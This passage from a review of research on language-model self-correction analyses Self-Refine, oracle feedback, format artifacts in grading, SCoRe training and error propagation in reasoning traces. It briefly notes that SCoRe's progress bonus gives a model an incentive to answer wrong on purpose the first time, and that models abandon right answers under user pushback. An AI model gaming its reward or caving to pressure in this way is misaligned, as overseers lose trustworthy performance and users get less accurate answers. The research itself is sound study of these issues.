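Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it using the comments, for up to four rounds. This worked well on tasks without a single right answer. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies, for example, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On GSM8K, accuracy barely changed. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, while ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%.

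The models mostly found nothing to fix. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94% of the maths solutions. When the researchers used the correct answers to select only the wrong solutions for revision, the three scores rose to 68.9%, 76.2% and 93.8%.

Huang and colleagues showed that other reported gains also depended on oracle feedback. They compared results with and without the correct answers for GPT-4 as well as GPT-3.5, and their benchmarks included CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

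| Model and test | First answer | With the correct answers | Unaided, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with the oracle, but random guessing in place of its revisions would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so picking a new one at random whenever the oracle rejected the last would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds and reach 87.9%. When the same model revised its answers without the oracle, it lost almost half of its accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

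None of the three wordings tested for the revision request raised accuracy. Depending on the wording, one round of revision on GSM8K lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points and Llama-2-70B's by 4 to 18.5 points.

Huang and colleagues also found a gain in *Self-Refine* that came from an incomplete first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the instruction to use all of them was clear only in the feedback prompt. When they put this instruction into the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

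Revision should also be compared with other uses of the same compute. Huang and colleagues compared a majority vote with a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's answers. With nine responses each, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%. A vote over only three answers scored 82.5%, while two rounds of unaided revision by a single model took five calls and scored 74.7%. The vote and the revision weren't compared directly, however, and the debate and revision experiments used different versions of GPT-3.5.

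A method's name may not show whether the model revises its answer unaided. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduced the CorrectBench benchmark, sorts methods into intrinsic correction, external correction and correction learned through fine-tuning, but lists Reflexion under both of the first two. Huang and colleagues had already said that Reflexion's reported gains relied on oracle labels.

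Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, studied a simpler kind of revision, in which a simulated user questions the model's answer. Across ten models and seven classification tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. It fell by 8 points when the user asked "Are you sure?" and by 23 when the user said "I don't think so" before asking. The user said this whether or not the answer was right.

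Every model in this experiment was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models did better than chance at picking which answers to change. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points. About 88% of its initial answers were right, so it changed more right answers than wrong ones.

The type of task probably explains part of the disagreement between the early papers. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that revision helps on some tasks where the model can check its answer against explicit constraints, but fails on open reasoning. A missing concept in a paragraph is easier to notice than a wrong inference in a fluent solution.

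### Twenty-nine models on three tests

In the most extensive recent study, Zhang tested 29 open models, with up to 123 billion parameters, in 82 combinations of model and task. The tasks were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). One round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

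Revision hurt in 39 of the 82 cases, a less bleak result than that of Huang and colleagues, but the size of the effect varied widely. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ.

For some combinations, Zhang also reports how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. These counts give the recovery rate r and the harm rate h, and therefore the fixed point r/(r + h).

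| Model and test | Before | After | Corrected | Spoiled | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 92.2% | 27 | 31 | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% |

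The two Llama models recovered the same share of their wrong answers. The 8B model gained 25.5 points despite a much higher harm rate, because it started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones. The 70B model started above its fixed point and, as expected, lost 1.1 points.

Revision changed which questions Phi-4-reasoning-plus got right, but barely changed how many. Of its 1,319 answers, 27 went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a net loss of four. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the model sampled its tokens at random. It was also limited to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and reached this limit in 650 of its first attempts and 546 of its revisions. It might behave differently with room to finish.

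Accuracy can also stay flat because of a rule in the program. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The program asked the model to reply KEEP or CHANGE and kept the first answer whenever the reply was unclear. The model replied KEEP 869 times, and the program kept the first answer by default another 432 times.

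To measure the effect of wording, Zhang gave 11 models five review instructions on BoolQ, keeping the first answers the same. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, with a neutral request to double-check lowering it least. Stronger encouragement to switch caused more additional changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These averages have no error bars, so small differences between the instructions may not mean much.

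Zhang then trained gates, small classifiers that decide whether to revise the first answer based on signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer has the required format. On BoolQ, the gate did better than both revising every answer and revising none in 19 of 25 runs. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer but rose to 86.0% with the gate.

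On GSM8K the gate beat both simple policies in only 5 of 28 runs, and on Corr2Cause in 5 of 25. For Llama-3.1-8B, it added 0.6 points to the 25.5-point gain from revision. For the Qwen coding model, it blocked all revision and so lost the entire 27.6-point gain. Even when Zhang's system could choose the best policy for each combination, the result was worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 combinations.

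Zhang treats the gating results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't seen during training. Zhang also couldn't link two summaries of Llama-3.1-70B's results on GSM8K, one showing a rise from 35.5% to 36.1% and the other a fall to 8.3%.

On Corr2Cause, three different models began with an accuracy of exactly 84.77%, and two of them had exactly the same score after revision. The simplest explanation is that they gave the same answer to every question, presumably "no", and that this answer is right 84.77% of the time. If so, the Qwen coding model's rise to 83.7% could mean that the review prompt, which told models to correct any answer the premises don't justify, led it to say "no" more often. This is an inference from the scores, but it is a reason not to read the gain as better causal reasoning.

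### Changes of format that look like corrections

A grading program has to find the answer in the model's text before it can grade it. Suppose a model solves the pen problem correctly but reaches its token limit just before it writes "profit: 48 euros" in the required form. The program finds no answer and marks the attempt wrong. If the model's second attempt is shorter and finishes within the limit, the program records a successful correction, even though the first solution was already correct.

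Chen and colleagues measured how much of the effect of revision comes from cases like this. They tested four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma-4-12B, in 29 combinations of model, task and prompt. They split each change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = content + format recovery − format loss.

*Content* is the net gain among questions where the program could read both answers. *Format recovery* is the share of all questions where the first answer was unreadable and the revised one was right. *Format loss* is the share where the first answer was right and the revised one was unreadable.

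On MMLU, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 14.5 points from revision, 13.8 of which came from format recovery. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 10.5 points, all from format recovery. In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect was typically 5.5 points larger than the content effect.

Format can also make revision look harmful. The researchers' original prompts often led the models to run out of tokens. With those prompts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 6.8 points on GSM8K, of which 6.5 were format effects. With repaired prompts, it gained 1.0 point. Format explained less of the 2-billion-parameter model's loss with the original prompts, only 12.3 of 21.3 points.

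This split attributes the whole improvement to format whenever the first answer was unreadable and the revised one is right, even if the model also corrected its reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They kept the text of both attempts, added a short phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" to each, and allowed the model to write only a valid option or number. This made every answer readable without another round of reasoning.

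If format explained everything, the gain from revision should now shrink to the content effect, and it mostly did. The paper reports that, in combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the test closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total effect and the content effect. It counts eight such combinations, but its own figures include only six. Closures in those six range from 55% to 85%, and their median is also 71%.

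For the 9-billion-parameter model on MMLU, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, but the content part was only 0.8, so several points remain unexplained. Revision may have corrected some of the unreadable solutions, or the added phrase may have prompted the model to work out an answer it didn't yet have. Format is clearly the main cause of these gains, but it may not be the only one.

When Chen and colleagues set format aside, the models with at least 4 billion parameters rarely revised their answers on most tasks. TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, was an exception, and the 4-billion-parameter model gained 3.0 points there from changes in content. On the tasks given to both these models and the two smallest, the larger models changed at most 3.1% of their readable answers, compared with 4.5% to 19.9% for the smallest. The smallest models' changes did more harm than good in five of six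 cases.

This leaves little room for a gate, which decides whether to accept each change, to improve results. The small models changed enough answers, but their confidence was a poor guide to which changes to accept. Confidence was more informative in the larger models, but they changed few answers. Only one of 25 combinations looked even marginally promising, and a gate chosen in advance gained half a point there.

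Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Their total gains ranged from 8.0 to 27.5 points, and the content part was zero in all five combinations. But the program couldn't read 22% to 49% of the first answers, which reflects the token limit more than the models' abilities. The remaining questions were probably easier, which left less to correct.

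In *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini revised its solutions to the Game of 24 using a checklist it had written itself, and its accuracy fell from 86.7% to exactly 0%. The revised answers probably no longer had the form that the grading program expected, since the model is unlikely to have replaced every correct solution with a wrong one.

### A suspiciously low starting score

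Format repair might also explain the largest GSM8K gain in Zhang's study. Llama-3.1-8B began at 17.4%, very low for a test of grade-school arithmetic, and 18 of the 28 models began below 50%. Llama-3.1-70B began at 35.5%, although Huang and colleagues had measured 62.0% for the older Llama-2-70B. Gemma-3-27B began at 21.2%, whereas the smaller and older Gemma-2-9B scored 86.5% in Jia and Mu's experiments. Something in the procedure must have lowered the initial scores.

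Unreadable answers can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-3-7B began at only 40.4% even though the program failed to read just 18 of its 1,319 first answers. That run allowed only 256 tokens, so the model may have run out partway through some solutions, and the program might then have taken an intermediate number as the final answer.

Many models may also have had to answer without writing out their steps, which would fit the scores. The scores of the four general Qwen2.5 models rise steadily with size, from 21.7% to 40.9%, while most of the models trained to reason at length began above 70%. If so, Llama-3.1-8B may have improved because it wrote out its reasoning for the first time when it reviewed its answer. However, the review prompt for arithmetic told models to give only a verdict and an answer.

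These explanations are inferences, and Zhang's counts don't show which is right. But under each of them, the 381 corrections would partly make up for a handicapped first attempt. A model can benefit from this only once, so the recovery rate would fall in the next round and accuracy would level off well below the fixed point of 65%.

### Whether weaker models correct more of their errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* argues that weaker models are better at correcting themselves. In one round of unaided revision on harder GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its wrong answers and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29.1%. A DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%, although its first answers were right much more often (94%, against 66% and 70% for the other two). The paper attributes this to DeepSeek's errors being deeper and less often slips in calculation.

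The difference is uncertain. DeepSeek had only 30 wrong answers and corrected five, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes the rates of both other models. The experiment also tested revision only on wrong answers, so it gives no harm rate and can't show whether revision would have raised any model's accuracy.

The evidence on error types is weaker still. Each model classified its own errors, and some models were bad at recognising them. Claude recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong. The shares for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) don't correspond to whole numbers out of 30, so the classification must have left some errors out. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 37% of Claude's, so if they were easier to correct than other errors, GPT-3.5 should have corrected more than Claude, but it corrected slightly fewer.

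A simpler explanation is that the models were correcting errors on different problems. DeepSeek had already solved the problems the other two got wrong, so its 30 errors came from the hardest ones, and perhaps from a few with a mistake in the answer key. If every wrong answer had the same chance of correction in each round, GPT-3.5 would have corrected about 61% of its errors after three rounds, Claude 64% and DeepSeek 42%. GPT-3.5 and Claude came close, with 68% and 61%, but DeepSeek corrected only 20%, so it seems to have been unable to correct most of its errors at all.

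This doesn't rule out the depth hypothesis, since hard problems may well produce deeper errors. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare correction rates for different types of error on problems of equal difficulty, or have several models revise the same wrong solutions.

The pattern reverses on harder problems. Wan and colleagues applied one round of Self-Refine to the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

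| Model | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 4 of 52 | 3 of 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5 of 53 | 3 of 7 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 46 | 5 of 14 | 4 of 46 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 | 7 of 17 | 6 of 43 | 44 |

Here the stronger models corrected more than a third of their wrong answers, and the weaker ones less than a tenth. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because GPT-4o can't solve most AIME problems however often it tries, while o3-mini can solve most of them and may succeed just by trying again. A model seems to correct best when its errors are on problems it can usually solve, which depends as much on the test as on the model.

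All four models solved only one or two more problems, despite their very different rates. The reasoning models did worse on other tasks, such as the Game of 24, where Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0%.

Wan and colleagues' own method did better. The model describes the problem in general terms, listing its variables and constraints, and then solves it again using this description, rather than criticising its first answer. GPT-4o-mini's average score over five tasks rose from 30% to 54%, while o3-mini's rose only from 73% to 78%. Huang and colleagues' objection to *Self-Refine* applies here too, because the second attempt comes with much more guidance than the first. Measuring the benefit of revision would require comparing the second attempt with a first attempt that starts from the same kind of description.

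### Errors in a model's own text

A model may leave an error uncorrected even when it has the knowledge to correct it. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the user made it, but stopped without correcting it when the claim was already in its own reply.

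Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 21% of the time when it is in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% over 14 models without special training in reasoning. The tests included trivial questions, GSM8K problems with an inserted mistake, and competition problems with real mistakes by other models. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97% on GSM8K.

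Part of this may be due to the error's position in the conversation rather than its author. After a user's message, the model writes a new reply and can solve the problem again. But a reply that already contains an answer looks finished, so the model is most likely to end it there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two factors.

The figure also doesn't measure how many mistakes a model could correct in practice. When Tsui showed models their own errors as someone else's work, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know enough to find them, or despite knowing enough.

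Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without any training. Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. These rarely contain words such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers without visible corrections. The long traces used to train reasoning models contain many such words, and those models had little or no blind spot.

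But every test case contained an error, so a model that treated every answer as wrong would also have scored well. The experiments show that "Wait" raises the recovery rate, but they do not measure the harm rate, which matters most for a model that is usually right.

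## Correction inside the long traces of reasoning models

Tsui's experiments suggest that reasoning models reconsider what they have already written much more readily than other models. Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning, the reward-based method used to train DeepSeek-R1. Whether a model learns to correct mistakes depends on exactly what earns a reward.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

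Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced the SCoRe method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model solves a problem, receives a fixed prompt about a possible error, and solves the problem again without being told whether its first answer was right. SCoRe uses a prompted second pass rather than one continuous trace, but it shows why correction is hard to teach.

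They first tried fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of a wrong solution and a right one. The model learned to correct mistakes in a fixed set of old solutions but became worse at correcting its own new mistakes. When they added pairs of two right solutions, revision no longer changed whether any answer was right.

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on the mistakes it currently makes, but the standard version also taught the model not to change its answers. A model can earn the full reward either by correcting a mistake or by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and the second is easier to learn.

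SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. The model can then gain only by improving the second attempt. In the second stage both attempts count, and there is a bonus for progress. If r1 and r2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

r1 + r2 + α × (r2 − r1),

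minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With α = 2, for example, two right answers earn 2, a corrected mistake earns 3, and a spoiled right answer costs 1. Any α above 1 makes a corrected mistake worth more than two right answers, so the model has some incentive to get the first attempt wrong on purpose. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where the first attempts improved too.

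The table shows the results on 500 MATH problems, with the recovery and harm rates calculated from the reported shares.

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Fine-tuned on wrong–right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the improvement in the effect of revision, which went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of this improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The original model's high rate of changing right answers to wrong ones also depended partly on the prompt, since it lost only 1.0 point with the Self-Refine method.

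SCoRe repaired more wrong answers on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with it rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second, while the untrained version gained 3.0 points. Both training stages seem to matter. On MATH, the gain from revision fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised the SCoRe model's accuracy by 7.4 points. When the model instead wrote 16 solutions and revised each one once, a vote over the revised solutions raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision, so the rates in the table may not hold in later rounds.

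### What a reward for the final answer teaches

DeepSeek-R1's training gave no bonus for progress. The model began to check its work and try other methods without a specific reward for either, but it could earn the same reward by getting more answers right on the first try.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured whether reinforcement learning improves a model's first answer or its later reflection. They had a language model mark every candidate answer in a trace, and compared the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer. Everything after the first candidate counts as reflection. In two open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the first candidate by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the accuracy gained through reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

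Fine-tuning on other models' traces had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues cut correct traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained models on equal amounts of text from each set. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. The researchers suggest that the extra reflection shows the model several ways to solve a problem.

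They also varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all. A larger share didn't make the models better at following a wrong candidate with a right one. Training on examples of correction therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to correct itself, as Kumar and colleagues had also found.

### After the first answer

Kang and colleagues applied the same analysis to eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 traces from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

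That 2% isn't a recovery rate, because most reflections followed an answer that was already right. Comparing first and final accuracy is more informative, so the table shows the net gain as a share of wrong first answers. The true recovery rate is at least this high, because the net gain subtracts the right answers that became wrong.

| Problems | Qwen3-8B, first → final | Net share repaired | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final | Net share repaired |
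|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% → 82.1% | 2% | 89.6% → 90.0% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% → 80.3% | 28% | 78.4% → 82.6% | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% |

On MATH-500, reflection seems to repair two thirds of the wrong first answers, but some of these repairs may not be real. If the program mistakes an intermediate result for an answer, the correct answer that follows looks like a correction. People who checked 426 of the marked candidates judged about 6% to be wrongly marked. Because only 5% to 8% of first answers on MATH-500 are wrong, a few such mistakes would change the two-thirds figure a lot.

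Averaged over the five sets, reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model. The models also distributed reflection oddly across the sets. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated an answer about seven times per trace on MATH-500 but fewer than four times on AIME 2025, where its first answer was much more often wrong.

### How errors form trees

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, argue that going on after the first solution can do harm, because errors multiply as the trace grows. They divide a trace into the first solution and the later ones that the model tries before it answers, and link the errors in each into a "forest of errors":

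1. A method based on OpenAI's o1 labels the errors and lists them in order.
2. For each error, a language model goes back through the earlier errors, nearest first, and scores from 1 to 5 how directly each one caused it.
3. The first earlier error with a score of at least 4 becomes its parent.
4. An error without a parent is the root of a new tree.

A root is roughly a source error, and most of its descendants are propagated errors. Suppose that in the pen problem the model wrongly writes 92 pens, then calculates a cost of 92 euros, 69 pens sold, a revenue of 138 euros and a profit of 46 euros. The count is the root, and its children are the cost and the number sold. The revenue is a child of the number sold, and the profit is a child of the revenue. The profit also depends on the cost, but the forest omits that arrow because each error can have only one parent. Tracing the wrong profit back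 through this tree would therefore miss the wrong cost.

Jiang and colleagues tested the links between errors by having four experts score 500 pairs of errors. The language model's decisions about whether one error caused another matched the experts' 94% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This is evidence for the links, but not for the labelling of the errors themselves.

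They then corrected errors by hand while the model was writing. When they corrected a descendant but not its ancestor, the ancestor produced at least one new error within the next 15 steps in 84% of cases. In the pen example, this would be like changing the revenue to 144 euros but leaving the number of pens sold at 69, which the model could still use to work out how many pens are left.

One experiment tested correction at the root by saving the model's state once a small tree had formed, then continuing from it twice, with and without a corrected root. With the correction, the final tree had 42% as many errors and was about half as deep. This is good evidence that correcting the source helps even after the error has begun to spread. It doesn't directly show that correcting a root works better than correcting a descendant, because the experiment on descendants used a different measure.

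The paper models the growth of each tree as a branching process. If every error produces ρ new errors on average, a root leads to

1 + ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …

errors in total, which approaches 1/(1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1. That is 2 errors for ρ = 0.5 and 5 for ρ = 0.8.

### First and later solutions

Jiang and colleagues measured the forests of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. In each cell, the first number is for the first solution and the second is the average for later solutions. The reproduction rate is how quickly errors produce further errors.

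| Problems | Trees | Errors per tree | Reproduction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 3.7 | 0.009 / 0.027 |
| MATH-500 | 3.9 / 5.6 | 5.6 / 7.7 | 0.047 / 0.102 |
| GPQA | 4.2 / 6.1 | 5.1 / 7.6 | 0.052 / 0.107 |
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 / 8.1 | 7.1 / 8.4 | 0.084 / 0.126 |

Later solutions have larger forests on every benchmark. But the error counts are suspiciously high. Multiplying trees by errors per tree gives about 22 errors in a typical first solution on MATH-500, even though the same model answers 95.9% of the problems correctly. Most of these errors must be harmless, corrected later, or not errors at all. A language model did the labelling, and the GPT-5-mini judge in *LUCID* became too strict towards the end of a trace. If this labeller has the same bias, later solutions would appear to contain more errors even if they didn't.

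The paper also offers a proof that the first solution is the best, but the proof compares only upper bounds on the chance of a wrong answer. It assumes that later solutions produce more roots, reproduce errors faster and run longer. It concludes that their upper bound is higher, but this doesn't imply that they are more likely to be wrong.

### Whether later solutions do harm

The paper's main table shows how later solutions changed the answer for five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Of the cases listed for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, 13.0% went from right to wrong, 79.9% stayed wrong and 7.1% went from wrong to right. These add up to 100% because the table leaves out cases where both the first and the later solutions were right.

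First solutions were wrong in 87.0% of the listed cases. Later solutions corrected 7.1 of those 87.0 percentage points, a recovery rate of about 8%. Across the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the recovery rate ranges from 1% to 8%.

The harm rate is harder to estimate because the table omits most correct first solutions. The paper puts the chance that later solutions mislead a correct first one at up to 21.2% in one place and up to 18.8% in another. Both figures appear in the table, 21.2% for GPQA-Diamond and 18.8% for AIME 2025, but neither is a harm rate. Qwen3-32B scored 68.9% on AIME 2025 in the main experiments. If the table describes similar traces, the model's harm rate on that benchmark was about 6%, and later solutions lowered its accuracy from about 71% to 69%.

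Even this loss is doubtful. The researchers also tested a rule that stops the model once its answer has settled. Every few steps, they interrupted the model with four differently worded requests for an answer, drew 12 answers to each, and stopped it if the same answer dominated all four sets. Used alone, this rule changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points across seven models and five benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, it saved 42% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 0.1 points. Later solutions therefore seem to mostly waste compute, neither helping nor hurting accuracy much.

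Kang and colleagues found a small gain from reflection for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, while the table in Jiang and colleagues' forest study shows more harm than repair. The two papers define a first attempt differently. Jiang and colleagues also limited traces to 16,000 tokens in their main experiments, which is about the average length Kang and colleagues measured for this model on this exam. If that limit also applied to the table, it would have cut off many late corrections.

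### True, refused and fake corrections

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues inserted a hint that there was an error in the first fifth of the trace and recorded how Qwen3-8B responded. In a *true correction*, the model finds the error and fixes it. In a *refusal*, it denies the error or leaves it unchanged. In a *fake correction*, it edits the text but goes on reasoning from the mistake. For example, it might change the number of pens the shop sold from 70 to 72 but still use a revenue of 140 euros.

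| When the hint came | True | Refused | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first solution | 67.1% | 0.5% | 32.4% |
| During later solutions | about 5% | 31.1% | 64.2% |

The large change suggests that the timing of a check matters a great deal. But these figures measure responses to a hint, so they don't show how often the model finds an error unprompted. Later solutions were also further from the error in the text. A model that had switched to another method might have had no reason to repair the error, and the experiment would count that as a refusal.

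Without hints, the same model also checked its work less as it went on, making 62.5% fewer reflections in its last solution than in its first. A strong judge model rated the remaining reflections as less complete and less likely to find the underlying cause of a mistake.

### How much of a correct trace the model needs

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, looked for unnecessary reasoning in 1,880 correct traces by four models on GSM8K and MATH-500. They cut each trace after k steps, forced the model to answer, and found the smallest k that gave the right answer. If this number is k* and the trace has N steps, its redundancy is

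1 − k*/N.

Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%, depending on the model and the benchmark. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it was still 46% to 85%. In six of the eight model-benchmark combinations, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. In one case, the model answered a question about the domain of log x² in its first step and then wrote 85 more steps. In a base-conversion problem, however, it needed all 45 steps.

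These percentages overstate how much of a trace a developer could cut. Finding the cut-off requires the answer key, and the forced answer might be a lucky guess that the model would abandon a few steps later. When GPT-4o-mini read the shortened traces, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%, so part of the effect comes from what the original model can work out without the text. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps contained the same final number. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats intermediate results before it finishes.

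Zhai and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of He and colleagues, whose models did much worse when filler replaced their reasoning. The two studies used different models and problems, and Zhai and colleagues kept at least one real step and excluded traces with wrong answers. It isn't clear whether these differences explain the whole gap.

Zhai and colleagues also give a theorem to explain the long traces. In their model, a problem requires K successful advances, and each attempt at an advance succeeds with probability p. They claim that if the reward ignores length, no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. This is false as stated, because a policy that stops only once it has made K advances always succeeds, and it takes K/p attempts on average. The proof leaves out policies that decide when to stop based on their successes.

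A weaker claim still holds. If a model can't tell whether it has finished and there is no penalty for extra text, its best option is to continue. This also assumes that further reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it may not hold for a model with a positive harm rate.

### Exploration, early checks and late revision

Long reasoning can improve accuracy even when revision after the first answer adds little. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini-2.5-Flash was 11.6 points more accurate with its thinking mode on. A long trace could help by letting the model explore several methods before it has an answer, check and repair steps along the way, or revise the answer afterwards. Kang and colleagues measured only the last of these separately. Their "first try" includes everything before the first candidate answer, which for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 was about 12,000 of 16,000 tokens.

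If a model writes 92 pens, notices the error and changes it to 96 before calculating the profit, the trace counts as right on the first try. This useful correction doesn't appear in the figures for reflection. Better first answers after reinforcement learning could therefore come from better early checking, wider exploration or fewer mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn to check early. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explicitly trains models to judge their own solutions, and even small models become much more accurate at it. It then has the models continue from partly corrupted reasoning and reports that they became better at noticing and correcting the errors. Like Tsui's experiments, this test measures how well models recover from errors, but not whether checking also does harm.

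To separate early checking from exploration, researchers would have to stop a model from revisiting its steps before its first answer, while still letting it try different methods and giving it the same number of tokens. Most of these experiments shorten the trace after the first answer, which changes neither the early checking nor the exploration.

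## Outside checks, votes and proof systems

A model that rechecks its own trace checks each step with the same knowledge that produced it. A solver, a test program or a proof checker adds information that the model didn't have. This can improve both rates that determine whether revision helps. The harm rate falls because the model keeps every answer that passes the check. The recovery rate may rise because a failed check shows that something is wrong, and sometimes where.

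However, a check catches only the errors it tests for. In the pen problem, a program that recalculates 12 × 8 will catch a count of 92 pens but not a misreading of the question.

### Revising logic programs with a solver

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate puzzles into answer set programming (ASP), a language for rules with exceptions, such as "a bird flies unless there is evidence that it is a penguin." A solver then looked for answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions that fit the rules. The model read the solver's output and either accepted the result or rewrote the program, up to a fixed number of times.

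The study covered five models and seven tests, including logic grids, unusual sudokus and planning problems. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them, and the models made about two revisions per problem. When the same models answered directly, without a solver, they averaged 51.3%.

Counts of the failed programs for the four reasoning models on three sets of puzzles show where most of the gain came from.

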